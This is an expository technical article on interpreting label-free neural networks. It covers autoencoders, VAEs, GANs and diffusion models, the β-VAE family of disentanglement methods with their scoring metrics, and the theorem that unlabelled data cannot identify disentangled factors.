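# Interpreting neural networks trained without labels: autoencoders, generative models and their latent spaces

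## Learning without labels, and why it makes interpretation harder

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful with example data. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes internally: which properties of an input it detects, where it represents them, and how they affect the output. Much of this research has dealt with classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories people named in advance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) noted in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* that methods for explaining trained networks had focused almost entirely on such models.

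Autoencoders, variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models learn from data without labels, such as a collection of photographs, and form their own internal variables to describe it. No one assigns meanings to these variables in advance, so anyone interpreting the network must find names for them after training, and suitable names may not exist.

### Supervised and unsupervised learning

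In supervised learning, each training example is a pair, an input x and a label y. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) gives image classification as a simple example. There, x is an image, y is the class a human assigned to it, and the network learns p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image. The network's last layer has one number per class, so we know which class each number represents before training starts.

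Unsupervised learning uses only the inputs x, without labels. A network can still learn to compress the data and restore it, or it can learn p(x), the probability distribution behind the data, and produce new examples from it. A network that learns p(x) in this way is called a generative model.

The border between supervised and unsupervised learning is somewhat blurry. One common training task hides part of an image and has the network predict it, so the hidden part serves as a label. GANs, described below, contain a classifier that sorts images into real and fake. In both cases the training procedure generates the labels automatically, and they don't name anything in the picture, so for interpretation these models count as trained without labels.

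Generative models are easier to interpret when a scientist chose the variables and knew what each stood for before fitting anything, as with a meteorologist's equations for the weather. Kingma and Welling have such scientific models in mind when they list among the attractions of generative models that one can write physical laws into them and that the results are usually intuitive and interpretable. A neural network that learns p(x) from photographs learns its own intermediate variables, so it does not automatically share this advantage.

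### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is two networks in a row. The encoder f turns an input x into a short list of numbers, the code z = f(x). The decoder g turns the code back into an input, g(z). Training adjusts both so that the output resembles the original as closely as possible, usually by minimising the average squared difference

‖x − g(f(x))‖²

over the training data. This quantity is the reconstruction loss.

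If the code had as many numbers as the input, the two networks could copy the image through and learn nothing. The usual remedy is a bottleneck, a code much shorter than the input. A grey image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 numbers. If the code has room for only ten, the encoder has to keep whatever varies most from picture to picture and discard the rest. Another remedy is to allow a long code but let only a few of its entries be active at once, as in the sparse autoencoders that researchers now use to interpret other networks. The space of all possible codes is the latent space, and each number in a code is a latent coordinate. These variables are called latent, meaning hidden, because they are part of the model but don't appear in the dataset.

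The reconstruction loss measures only how closely the output matches the input, not how the codes are arranged. Two similar images may therefore have distant codes, and a point halfway between two good codes may decode to a blurred image. The codes are not fully determined even when both networks are linear. In that case, the best autoencoder of a given code length is closely related to principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The code captures the same subspace as the leading components, but its individual coordinates need not line up with any of them.

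### Variational autoencoders

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave the latent space more order by assuming that data are generated in two steps. The process first draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and then draws an observation x from a distribution p(x|z) that depends on the code. Their prior is the standard normal distribution, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. The decoder network defines p(x|z).

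The natural goal is to choose parameters that maximise p(x), the probability of the training data. This requires summing p(x|z)p(z) over every possible code z, which can't be done exactly or estimated efficiently when a neural network computes p(x|z). The VAE therefore adds an encoder, q(z|x), to estimate the codes that could plausibly have produced a given x. Unlike a plain encoder, it outputs a distribution instead of a point. For each coordinate j, the network outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the code is drawn at random from the corresponding Gaussian, so an image's codes are spread over a small region of latent space.

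The training objective follows from an identity. Since ln p(x) does not depend on z, averaging it over codes from the encoder changes nothing. Bayes' rule lets one write p(x) as p(x,z)/p(z|x), and multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) splits the logarithm into two parts:

ln p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The other part therefore never exceeds ln p(x), which statisticians also call the evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The gap between the ELBO and ln p(x) is the error in the encoder's guess about which codes produced x. Kingma and Welling point out that raising the ELBO improves the generative model and makes the encoder more accurate at the same time.

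For training, the ELBO is more useful in a rearranged form:

ELBO(x) = E[ ln p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

E denotes an average over codes drawn from the encoder, and the term containing it is the reconstruction term. This term is high when the decoder, given a code from the cloud for x, assigns a high probability to x. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, it equals the negative squared error of the plain autoencoder, up to a scale and a constant. The KL term, a penalty on the code, is zero if the encoder returns the prior for every input, and it grows as the cloud for x moves away from the origin or shrinks to a point.

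Because both distributions are Gaussian, the charge has a closed formula and is a plain sum over coordinates. One coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then σ² = 0.25 and ln σ² ≈ −1.386, so the KL penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) ≈ 0.82 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). About 0.5 of this comes from moving the mean one unit from zero and about 0.32 from halving the spread. With the same mean and σ = 0.1, the penalty would be about 2.31 nats. Using a coordinate lowers the total loss only if its information improves the reconstruction term by more than the penalty.

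A VAE can leave some of its latent coordinates idle. When using a coordinate does not improve reconstruction enough to offset its KL penalty, training favours μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, which makes the penalty zero but means the coordinate carries no information about the input. In experiments with handwritten digits and photographs of a face, Kingma and Welling found that superfluous latent variables did not lead to overfitting, which they attributed to the regularising effect of the variational bound. A sensible first step in interpreting a VAE is therefore to check each coordinate's KL term, averaged over the data, which separates the coordinates in use from the idle ones before anyone looks at images.

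Training requires computing how the objective changes with each parameter, but drawing the code z at random obscures how z depends on the encoder. The reparameterisation trick solves this by drawing a standard normal number ε separately and setting z = μ + σε, which makes z a differentiable function of μ and σ.

The KL term pushes the clouds to stay near the origin and keep some width. They therefore tend to overlap, so neighbouring codes have to decode to similar images, and a random draw from the prior has a reasonable chance of decoding to something that looks like the data. But neither term in the ELBO rewards a coordinate for representing a meaningful feature such as the tilt of a digit. Researchers have disputed for years whether changing the objective can give each coordinate a single meaning, a property called disentanglement.

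### Generative adversarial networks and diffusion models

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a vector z of random noise, drawn from a fixed, simple distribution, into an image G(z). The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from G. Training adjusts D to increase E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))] and G to decrease it. The paper proves that, for networks of unlimited capacity, G has a single optimum, at which the generated images follow exactly the distribution of the real ones and D equals ½ everywhere. The latent space of a GAN is the space of noise vectors z, which a later tutorial, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), calls latent variables. The proof covers only the overall distribution of images, so it doesn't determine which z produces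 which image. The original design also has no encoder, so a researcher can generate an image from a given z but has no built-in way to find the z for a given photograph. If training goes badly, G can map many values of z to the same output, so the photograph may not even have a z of its own.

The diffusion model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. The process adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image x₀ 1,000 times, until almost nothing of the image remains. After t steps the result is xₜ = √ᾱₜ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t, with squared error as its loss. To make a new image, sampling starts from pure noise x₁₀₀₀ and runs the network step by step, each time removing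 some of the predicted noise and, except at the last step, adding a little fresh noise. All of x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ are formally latent variables, but each is as large as the image (3,072 numbers for a 32 × 32 colour image), so no bottleneck forces the model to summarise the image. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) points out that, unlike in a VAE, the path from image to latent is a fixed procedure that involves no training, so whatever the model has learned about images must be in the denoising network. The fresh noise also complicates interpretation, because the same x₁₀₀₀ leads to different images on different runs. Some systems, such as Stable Diffusion, run the diffusion on an autoencoder's codes instead of on pixels, and there "latent" usually refers to the autoencoder's code.

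### What a label gives the interpreter

A saliency map scores each pixel of an input by its contribution to one chosen output. For a network with outputs f₁, f₂ and so on, the method computes a score aᵢ(fⱼ, x) for each pixel i of the input x, so the researcher must first choose j. This is easy with a classifier, where the usual choice is the true class or the class with the highest predicted probability. For a photograph of a cat, the researcher picks the "cat" output and gets a map of the pixels that contributed to it.

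Crabbé and van der Schaar illustrate the supervised case with an idealised model of prostate cancer risk. Its two outputs are the probability that a patient dies with treatment and the probability that the patient dies without it. A doctor can look for the features that raised either one, and the difference between them is also meaningful, as the effect of the treatment. They then replace the risk model with an encoder. Its outputs are latent coordinates, and "there is no obvious way for the user to choose an axis" to explain. One can compute a map for every coordinate, but a code of length ten then gives ten maps, each explaining a number that itself needs explaining. Learning that the pixels in the top left corner raised coordinate 7 by 0.3 is of little use without knowing what coordinate 7 represents. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid choosing an axis by explaining the code as a whole.

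Other explanation methods look for the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and they run into a related problem. One such method estimates how the loss on a test example would change if a given training example had been left out of training. For a classifier, that loss compares the prediction with a label, but an autoencoder's loss depends on both the encoder and the decoder. Researchers often keep only the encoder, so the scores partly reflect a decoder they don't use.

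Generators are hard to interpret for a different reason. A GAN or diffusion model outputs a whole image, made up of thousands of numbers, and no single number is the score to explain. One can attribute a pixel's brightness to the entries of the code, but hardly anybody wants to know about a single pixel. People are more likely to ask why a generated face is smiling, and the generator has no output for "smiling". One could attach a smile classifier and explain its score, but that reintroduces labels.

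Labels give meanings to a classifier's outputs but not to its hidden units, which have no predefined meaning, just like the coordinates of an autoencoder's code. The labelled outputs still help researchers measure what a hidden unit does. A researcher can switch off a unit and record how much the "cat" score drops. In an autoencoder, the same experiment changes the output picture, and someone has to look at the picture and describe what changed.

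### Reading a code by decoding it

A decoder turns any code into an image. This makes it possible to run a latent traversal, which means taking the code of an image, changing one coordinate step by step while holding the others fixed, decoding each result and seeing how the image changes. Classifiers lack this advantage because they do not come with a network that turns their hidden values back into images.

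Researchers have explored latent spaces by decoding chosen points since VAEs and GANs were introduced. Kingma and Welling trained VAEs with only two latent coordinates and decoded a grid of codes to make a map of the latent space in pictures. They spaced the grid in equal steps of prior probability along each coordinate, so more of the pictures come from regions where codes are common. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between points in the z space of their GAN and showed the digits generated along the way.

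A made-up example shows what a traversal can and cannot reveal. Suppose the data are 64 × 64 pixel images, all black except for an 8 × 8 white square that may be anywhere in the frame. The square has 57 possible positions in each direction, so there are 3,249 different images. Two numbers identify each image: the horizontal position h and the vertical position v of the square's centre, measured from the middle of the frame and scaled to run from −1 to 1. An autoencoder with two latent coordinates can reconstruct these images perfectly.

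One such autoencoder has the code (h, v), so an image with the square at h = 0.6 and v = 0.2 gets the code (0.6, 0.2). Traversing the first coordinate moves the square sideways, and traversing the second moves it up and down. A person viewing these traversals would quickly label both coordinates correctly.

Another autoencoder has the code (h + v, h − v), so it encodes the same image as (0.8, 0.4). Its decoder recovers h as half the sum of the two numbers, 0.6, and v as half their difference, 0.2, and draws the same square. Both autoencoders have zero reconstruction loss, so the loss doesn't favor either. But in the second one, increasing the first coordinate from 0.8 to 1.0 moves the square diagonally, to h = 0.7 and v = 0.3. Moving it only sideways requires changing both coordinates by the same amount.

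A saliency map would do little to distinguish these two models, while the traversal shows the difference immediately. Suppose each encoder finds the square's position by averaging the positions of the white pixels. In both models, the pixels that contribute to the first coordinate are then the pixels of the square, and the maps differ only in how the scores vary from one side of the square to the other.

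A traversal that leaves the region where real codes lie can show effects that have nothing to do with the data. In the mixed model, the range of the first coordinate depends on the second. When the second is 0.4, raising the first to 1.6 moves the square to the side of the frame (h = 1), and raising it further would push part of the square out of the picture. No training image has a code beyond that point, and we can't predict what the decoder will draw there.

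When the images show one square on a black background, a person can notice that a coordinate moves the square diagonally and undo the mixing by hand, because they already think of position as horizontal and vertical. In a model of faces with ten or a hundred coordinates, changing one coordinate may alter apparent age and lighting together. Nobody has a complete list of the ways faces differ, so it is much harder to say what the unmixed coordinates would be.

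## The view that training can give each latent coordinate one meaning

Researchers who work on disentanglement want training to give each latent coordinate one meaning, so that nobody has to separate mixed meanings by hand afterwards. A photograph has thousands of pixels, for example, but they assume that a much smaller number of facts about the scene, such as which objects it contains and how the light falls on them, determines most of the pixel values. If so, a good code would use one latent coordinate for each of these facts.

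### The case for one coordinate per factor

In *Representation Learning* (2012), Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently of each other, and that only a few of them change from one moment to the next. For example, a cup can slide across a table without changing colour. They distinguished disentanglement, which separates these factors, from invariance, where a network becomes insensitive to whatever doesn't matter for its current task. They advised separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. In *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio wrote that if we could identify and separate the factors, "we would have almost solved the learning problem". A new task would probably depend on only one or a few of them, and a learner could find those quickly if each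 had its own place in the code.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, turned this programme into a method. Their example is a simulator that picks an object's shape, colour and size independently, so if it can draw a small green apple, it can also draw small red apples and big green ones. If a code keeps these properties in separate coordinates, a simple classifier that relies on shape would keep working when size and colour vary. Someone interpreting the network could also give each coordinate a single name that holds for every image.

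Statistical independence alone does not give each latent coordinate one meaning. Higgins and colleagues pointed out that older methods such as principal component analysis already project data onto independent axes, which generally don't match the factors. An earlier paper, *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), had added constraints from neuroscience, requiring that the code contain little redundancy and that the training images cover each factor in small, continuous steps.

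### What raising β does

The β-VAE changes one number in the VAE's objective:

E[ ln p(x|z) ] − β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues derived it from a constrained problem: reconstruct as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a fixed limit. The standard method for such problems replaces the limit with a penalty on each nat of KL, and β is the size of that penalty. They hypothesised that setting β above 1 would force the model to encode images efficiently, and that the most efficient encoding would follow the independent factors.

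A simplified case shows what the price does. Suppose a factor follows a normal distribution and contributes a variance of s² to the image, summed over all pixels, and suppose the decoder is linear with noise of variance 1. A coordinate that carries R nats about the factor reduces the squared error from s² to s²·e^(−2R), at a cost of βR. The loss

½·s²·e^(−2R) + βR

is smallest at R = ½ ln(s²/β) if s² is larger than β, and at R = 0 otherwise.

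At β = 1, a strong factor with s² = 16 gets 1.39 nats and a weak one with s² = 3 gets 0.55, and each leaves a squared error of 1. At β = 4, the strong factor gets only 0.69 nats, so the encoder represents it less precisely and its error rises to 4. The weak factor gets no nats, so its coordinate is unused and its full error of 3 remains. The total error rises from 2 to 7. At β = 16, the strong factor's coordinate is also unused, and the code carries no information.

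Higgins and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. Higher β often made the coordinates cleaner but blurred the reconstructions and lost some factors, especially those that change few pixels. This is a problem for interpretation because people can care a lot about a property that changes few pixels, such as the direction of someone's gaze in a photograph.

As β rises, the coordinates separate the factors better at first and then worse. If β is too low, the encoder can spread a factor over several coordinates. If β is so high that the code lacks the capacity to represent every factor separately, it merges several of them. The best value depends on the data and the architecture, and longer codes need a higher β. Higgins and colleagues could not compute the best value in advance, so they chose it using labels for some of the factors or by looking at traversals.

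Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, examined the order in which factors enter a code. They used dSprites, a set of computer-drawn images of white shapes on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. They gave a decoder the true factors through noisy channels and let the total information in the channels grow from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below 5 nats the channels carried only position. At 7.3 nats the reconstructions also had the right size, at 15.4 the right shape and at 23.8 the right rotation.

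They then trained a VAE on the same schedule. They replaced β·KL in the loss with γ·|KL − C|, where γ = 1,000 keeps the KL term close to a target C that rises slowly from zero. On a coloured version of dSprites, each active coordinate changed one property in the traversals, and the reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. The paper's explanation for why coordinates line up with factors depends on the encoder adding independent noise to each coordinate.

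### The three parts of the KL term

β multiplies the whole KL term, which contains several distinct penalties. To separate them, let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, the average of q(z|x) over all images x, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of coordinate j alone. The ratio q(z|x)/p(z) inside the KL term can then be written as a product:

q(z|x)/p(z) = [ q(z|x)/q(z) ] · [ q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ] · [ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)/∏ⱼ p(zⱼ) ]

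The inserted terms cancel. Taking logarithms and averaging over images and their codes gives the decomposition that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, published:

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about which image it came from. The middle term, the total correlation, measures every kind of dependence between coordinates, not just linear correlation, and is zero only if they are independent. The last term, the coordinate-wise KL, keeps each coordinate's overall distribution close to the standard normal.

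If the codes are normally distributed, their total correlation is half the difference between the log of the product of the coordinates' variances and the log determinant of the covariance matrix (*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, 2020). For two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, this is −½ ln(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.51 nats.

The example of the moving white square shows why this term might favour unmixed coordinates. If h and v are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the code (h, v) has a total correlation of zero. The coordinates of the mixed code (h + v, h − v) are dependent, because h + v reaches its maximum only when the square is in a corner, where h − v must be zero. Ignoring encoder noise, the total correlation of the mixed code is 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 nats. Penalising total correlation would therefore favour the code that people find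 easier to read. This advantage disappears if h and v follow the same normal distribution, since their sum and difference are then independent too. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues generalised this exception in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), proving that unlabelled data alone cannot single out the disentangled code.

### β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE

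*Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) attributes the β-VAE's blurry reconstructions to the mutual information term. Raising β increases the penalty on all the information the code stores about the image, including information needed to recover the factors. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts γ times the total correlation. Chen and colleagues independently arrived at an equivalent objective, the β-TCVAE, which multiplies only the total correlation by β. DIP-VAE, by Abhishek Kumar and colleagues, pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards that of the prior, where different coordinates have zero covariance.

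| Method | Weight on mutual information | Weight on total correlation | Weight on coordinate-wise KL | Additional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | none |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | none |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | none |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | covariance between coordinates |

Covariance is easy to compute but detects only linear dependence. In the example of the square, h + v and h − v have zero covariance, so DIP-VAE's penalty on covariance between coordinates would be the same for the mixed code and the unmixed one.

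Total correlation detects the difference but is hard to compute, because q(z) is a mixture of one Gaussian per training image. FactorVAE estimates it with a second network, a classifier D. Each coordinate is shuffled separately across a batch of codes, which removes any dependence between coordinates but keeps each one's distribution. D learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and D/(1 − D) approximates the ratio of q(z) to the product of the q(zⱼ). Kim and Mnih found that this estimate was consistently too low, although the true total correlation still fell during training. The β-TCVAE avoids the second network by estimating q(z) from the current batch with a weighting formula, but this estimate is also biased.

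A low total correlation does not guarantee a useful code. As Kim and Mnih noted, a model whose latent coordinates carry no information about the input has a total correlation of zero, so the score is informative only alongside the reconstruction error.

### InfoGAN

InfoGAN, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2016, pursues the same goal in a GAN. It splits the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, and adds a network Q that estimates c from the generated image. The generator is also trained to produce images from which Q can estimate c accurately. This raises a lower bound on the mutual information between c and the image, so the image has to depend on c.

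The β-VAE penalises mutual information between images and latent codes, while InfoGAN rewards it, yet both seemed to produce interpretable coordinates. Kim and Mnih took this to suggest that penalising mutual information more than a VAE does may be unnecessary. They added that the two methods use somewhat different versions of the quantity, since the β-VAE's involves codes inferred from real images and InfoGAN's involves images generated from chosen codes.

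In their experiments on dSprites, a more stable variant of InfoGAN learned only size and scored poorly, though they had not searched extensively for a better architecture. Higgins and colleagues found that InfoGAN isolated the presence of sunglasses in photographs of celebrities, while their β-VAE did not cleanly separate it. On rendered chairs, however, InfoGAN's continuous variable captured either rotation or width, never both in the same model.

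### Scoring a code

Traversals can reveal a bad model, but judging thousands of them by eye is slow and subjective. If the true factors are known, researchers can compute a score instead.

Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). Write I(zⱼ; v) for the number of nats that coordinate j reveals about a factor v, and H(v) for the factor's entropy, the total uncertainty about it. For each factor, the measure takes the two coordinates that reveal the most and computes

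( I(best; v) − I(second best; v) ) / H(v)

The MIG is the average of this gap over all known factors. If the best coordinate carries 0.9 nats of information about a factor, the second best carries 0.3 nats and the factor's entropy is 1.2 nats, the gap is (0.9 − 0.3)/1.2 = 0.5. In the square example, the code (h, v) scores 1, while the mixed code scores 0 because its two coordinates carry the same amount of information about h, and likewise about v.

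MIG measures whether each factor is encoded in a single coordinate. It doesn't directly check whether each coordinate encodes only one factor, so a representation could still score well if one coordinate encoded two factors and no other coordinate carried information about either.

The DCI disentanglement score, from a 2018 framework by Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams, looks from the coordinate's side. The name stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a regression model to predict each factor from the whole code and reads off the importance Rᵢⱼ of coordinate i for factor j, for instance the absolute size of its weight. Dividing a coordinate's importances by their sum gives proportions Pᵢⱼ, and the coordinate's score is

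Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ)

where the entropy H uses a logarithm whose base is the number of factors, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The overall score averages the Dᵢ and gives more weight to coordinates with more total importance. With two factors, a coordinate whose importances are 0.9 and 0.1 scores about 0.53, and one that matters equally for both scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor across coordinates, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

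### What the original experiments found

dSprites contains 737,280 images, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations, and 32 positions in each direction. Higgins and colleagues scored models on it with an earlier measure. They drew pairs of images that shared the value of one factor, averaged the absolute differences between their codes, and trained a linear classifier to name the shared factor. A β-VAE with β = 4 reached 99.23%, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN.

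Each of these figures comes from ten training runs scored three times. Higgins and colleagues discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs that had diverged, so the figures describe what a good run can do. The first ten principal components of the pixels, which are not considered disentangled, scored 84.9%. In a second test, a linear classifier predicted the actual values of the factors from the code. The β-VAE averaged 43.0% and the principal components 41.3%, a much smaller difference than in the first test, while the ordinary VAE scored 21.8%.

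Kim and Mnih found a worse problem with the measure. They showed a β-VAE whose code ignored rotation but still scored 100%, because the classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination. Their replacement measure holds one factor fixed over a batch of images, finds the coordinate that varies least, and predicts the factor from that coordinate by majority vote. On this measure, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 over ten random seeds and the best β-VAE setting about 0.73, with nearly equal reconstruction error. Both methods found position and size but did poorly on rotation and shape. Shape takes three separate values, so it is poorly suited to continuous latent coordinates.

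On a set of computer-drawn faces, the first β-VAE experiments showed only a modest gain over the VAE. Every model separated lighting from the vertical angle of the head, and the β-VAE was mainly better at turning the head smoothly from side to side over a wider range. Chen and colleagues later scored models on dSprites and on faces with recorded angles and lighting. The β-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG, but about half of its runs could still do poorly, and the method does not identify which ones. Across 40 random initialisations per setting, β-TCVAEs with lower total correlation had higher MIG on average.

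The assumption that factors are independent fails when some combinations of them are rarer than others. Chen and colleagues tested such a case on faces that varied only in two pose angles, making some poses up to four times as common as others. The β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, but did so less often.

### Photographs, and attempts to scale up

All these scores compare a code with a record of the true factors. MIG needs the factor values for each image, and the scores of Higgins and of Kim and Mnih also need images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary. A program that draws shapes can provide this, but a collection of photographs usually can't. If the collection records only a few attributes, the score covers only those. Researchers need labels to confirm the finding, which weakens the claim to have found meaning without them. Locatello and colleagues trained more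 than 14,000 models and could not reliably pick out the good ones without labels.

For photographs, researchers have therefore relied mostly on traversals. On CelebA, about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, the ordinary VAE in Higgins and colleagues' comparison changed the angle of the head together with emotion and gender, while the β-VAE changed the angle more or less alone. Another β-VAE coordinate ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, so it changed both age and gender. Chen and colleagues listed 15 attributes that the β-TCVAE had found on the same photographs, and by their own labels some of these share a coordinate. Moving one way along one such coordinate adds a moustache and moving the other way adds glasses, so the coordinate as a whole has no single meaning, although each direction is easy to name.

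More recent work has mostly tried to ease the trade-off with reconstruction. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) criticises Burgess and colleagues' hand-set capacity schedule as hard to control across datasets. It instead combines a β-VAE with a diffusion model, whose denoising steps let information in gradually. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) puts the earlier ideas into one loss, bfVAE, with settings β, γ and C. Setting γ and C to zero gives the β-VAE, and setting β to 1 and C to zero gives FactorVAE.

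Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, compared six kinds of VAE on five datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. All the datasets except CelebA were drawn or photographed under controlled conditions. No method won on all five. The β-VAE got worse on complex data when the number of factors came close to the number of latent coordinates, as one would expect if a high penalty per nat of information shuts down coordinates the model needs. They also measured how strongly the decoder's output changed when they set a coordinate to a fixed value. Within each dataset, models with higher DCI scores tended to have a weaker average effect per coordinate. They attribute this to the penalty on information. When β is above 1, the model suppresses the coordinates that carry little information,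 which then barely affect the picture, and concentrates the information it keeps in the others.

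## The view that unlabelled data cannot settle which coordinates are right

The methods in the previous section look for a code whose coordinates are statistically independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that independence isn't enough to identify the right code. For any set of independent factors, there are infinitely many other sets that are also independent, produce exactly the same data and mix all the original factors together. Finding the right code from unlabelled data therefore requires an inductive bias (a built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well) that suits the data.

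### The theorem

Suppose a process draws at least two factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) independently, so that their joint density is p(z) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ), and then produces an image x from them. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the possible values of z onto themselves, that satisfy

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every u

P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for every u

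The condition on the derivatives means that changing any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z). The equality of probabilities means that f(z) has the same distribution as z, so its coordinates are independent too.

Let ẑ = f(z). The same distribution of images could have come from another process, which draws ẑ from p, converts it back with z = f⁻¹(ẑ) and then produces the image as before. A code with one coordinate for each zᵢ is completely mixed with respect to ẑ, and vice versa. A method that receives only images has to return the same answer for both processes, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this result holds even with infinitely many images.

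The simplest case has two factors that follow independent standard normal distributions, say the hair length z₁ and head angle z₂ of a face. Rotating them by 45° gives

ẑ₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The new coordinates therefore have the same distribution as the old ones, but raising ẑ₁ by 1 raises hair length by 0.71 and lowers the head angle by 0.71. The ordinary VAE uses this distribution as its prior, so the prior gives no reason to prefer hair length and head angle to the two mixtures.

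Rotation alone doesn't work for uniform factors, since it leaves the white square's mixed code (h + v, h − v) with dependent coordinates. The proof gets round this by changing the scale of each factor before the rotation and changing it back afterwards:

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, the chance that the factor takes a value no larger than this one. The results are uniform between 0 and 1.
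2. Convert each of these numbers to the standard normal value with the same cumulative probability.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the points, with no zero entries. The 45° rotation qualifies.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 treat each coordinate separately, so only the matrix mixes them. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f.

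If the white square's position is treated as continuous and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each direction, a square at (0.84, 0.5) is well to the right and halfway up. The corresponding normal values are about (1, 0), the rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71), and converting back gives the code (0.76, 0.76). Over the whole dataset these codes are uniform and independent, exactly like the true positions, so their total correlation, and any penalty on it, is zero. The code is still hard to interpret, because raising its first coordinate from 0.76 to 0.84 while holding the second fixed moves the square both right and down, from (0.84, 0.5) to about (0.89, 0.42).

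### The older problem of nonlinear independent component analysis

Statisticians had met the same difficulty in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from observations that mix them. For example, two microphones in a room may each record the voices of two people talking at once. If the mixing is linear and the sources are independent, one can recover them up to order and scale, provided at most one of them is Gaussian. With more than one Gaussian source this fails, because rotating independent Gaussian sources of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as in the 45° example.

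If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed this in 1999, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) summarises their result as a fundamental non-identifiability, in which infinitely many solutions have independent components. A recipe called the Darmois construction shows how easily such solutions arise. For two recordings x₁ and x₂, compute

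u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

These two numbers are always independent and uniform, whatever the recordings contain. But u₁ is the first microphone's signal on a different scale, with both voices still in it, so finding independent components is not evidence of having found the speakers. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) concludes that every identifiability result in ICA must rely on additional assumptions, such as linear mixing.

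Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem would not surprise people who knew this literature. They added an explicit way to construct an alternative set of factors in which every coordinate depends on every original factor.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrary processes, but real images come from processes with particular structure, and training a neural network favours some solutions over others. A decoder for the code (h, v) only has to draw a square at a given position, while a decoder for the warped code has to undo the warp first, which may well be harder to learn. In that case training would tend to find the readable code, even though both codes fit the data equally well.

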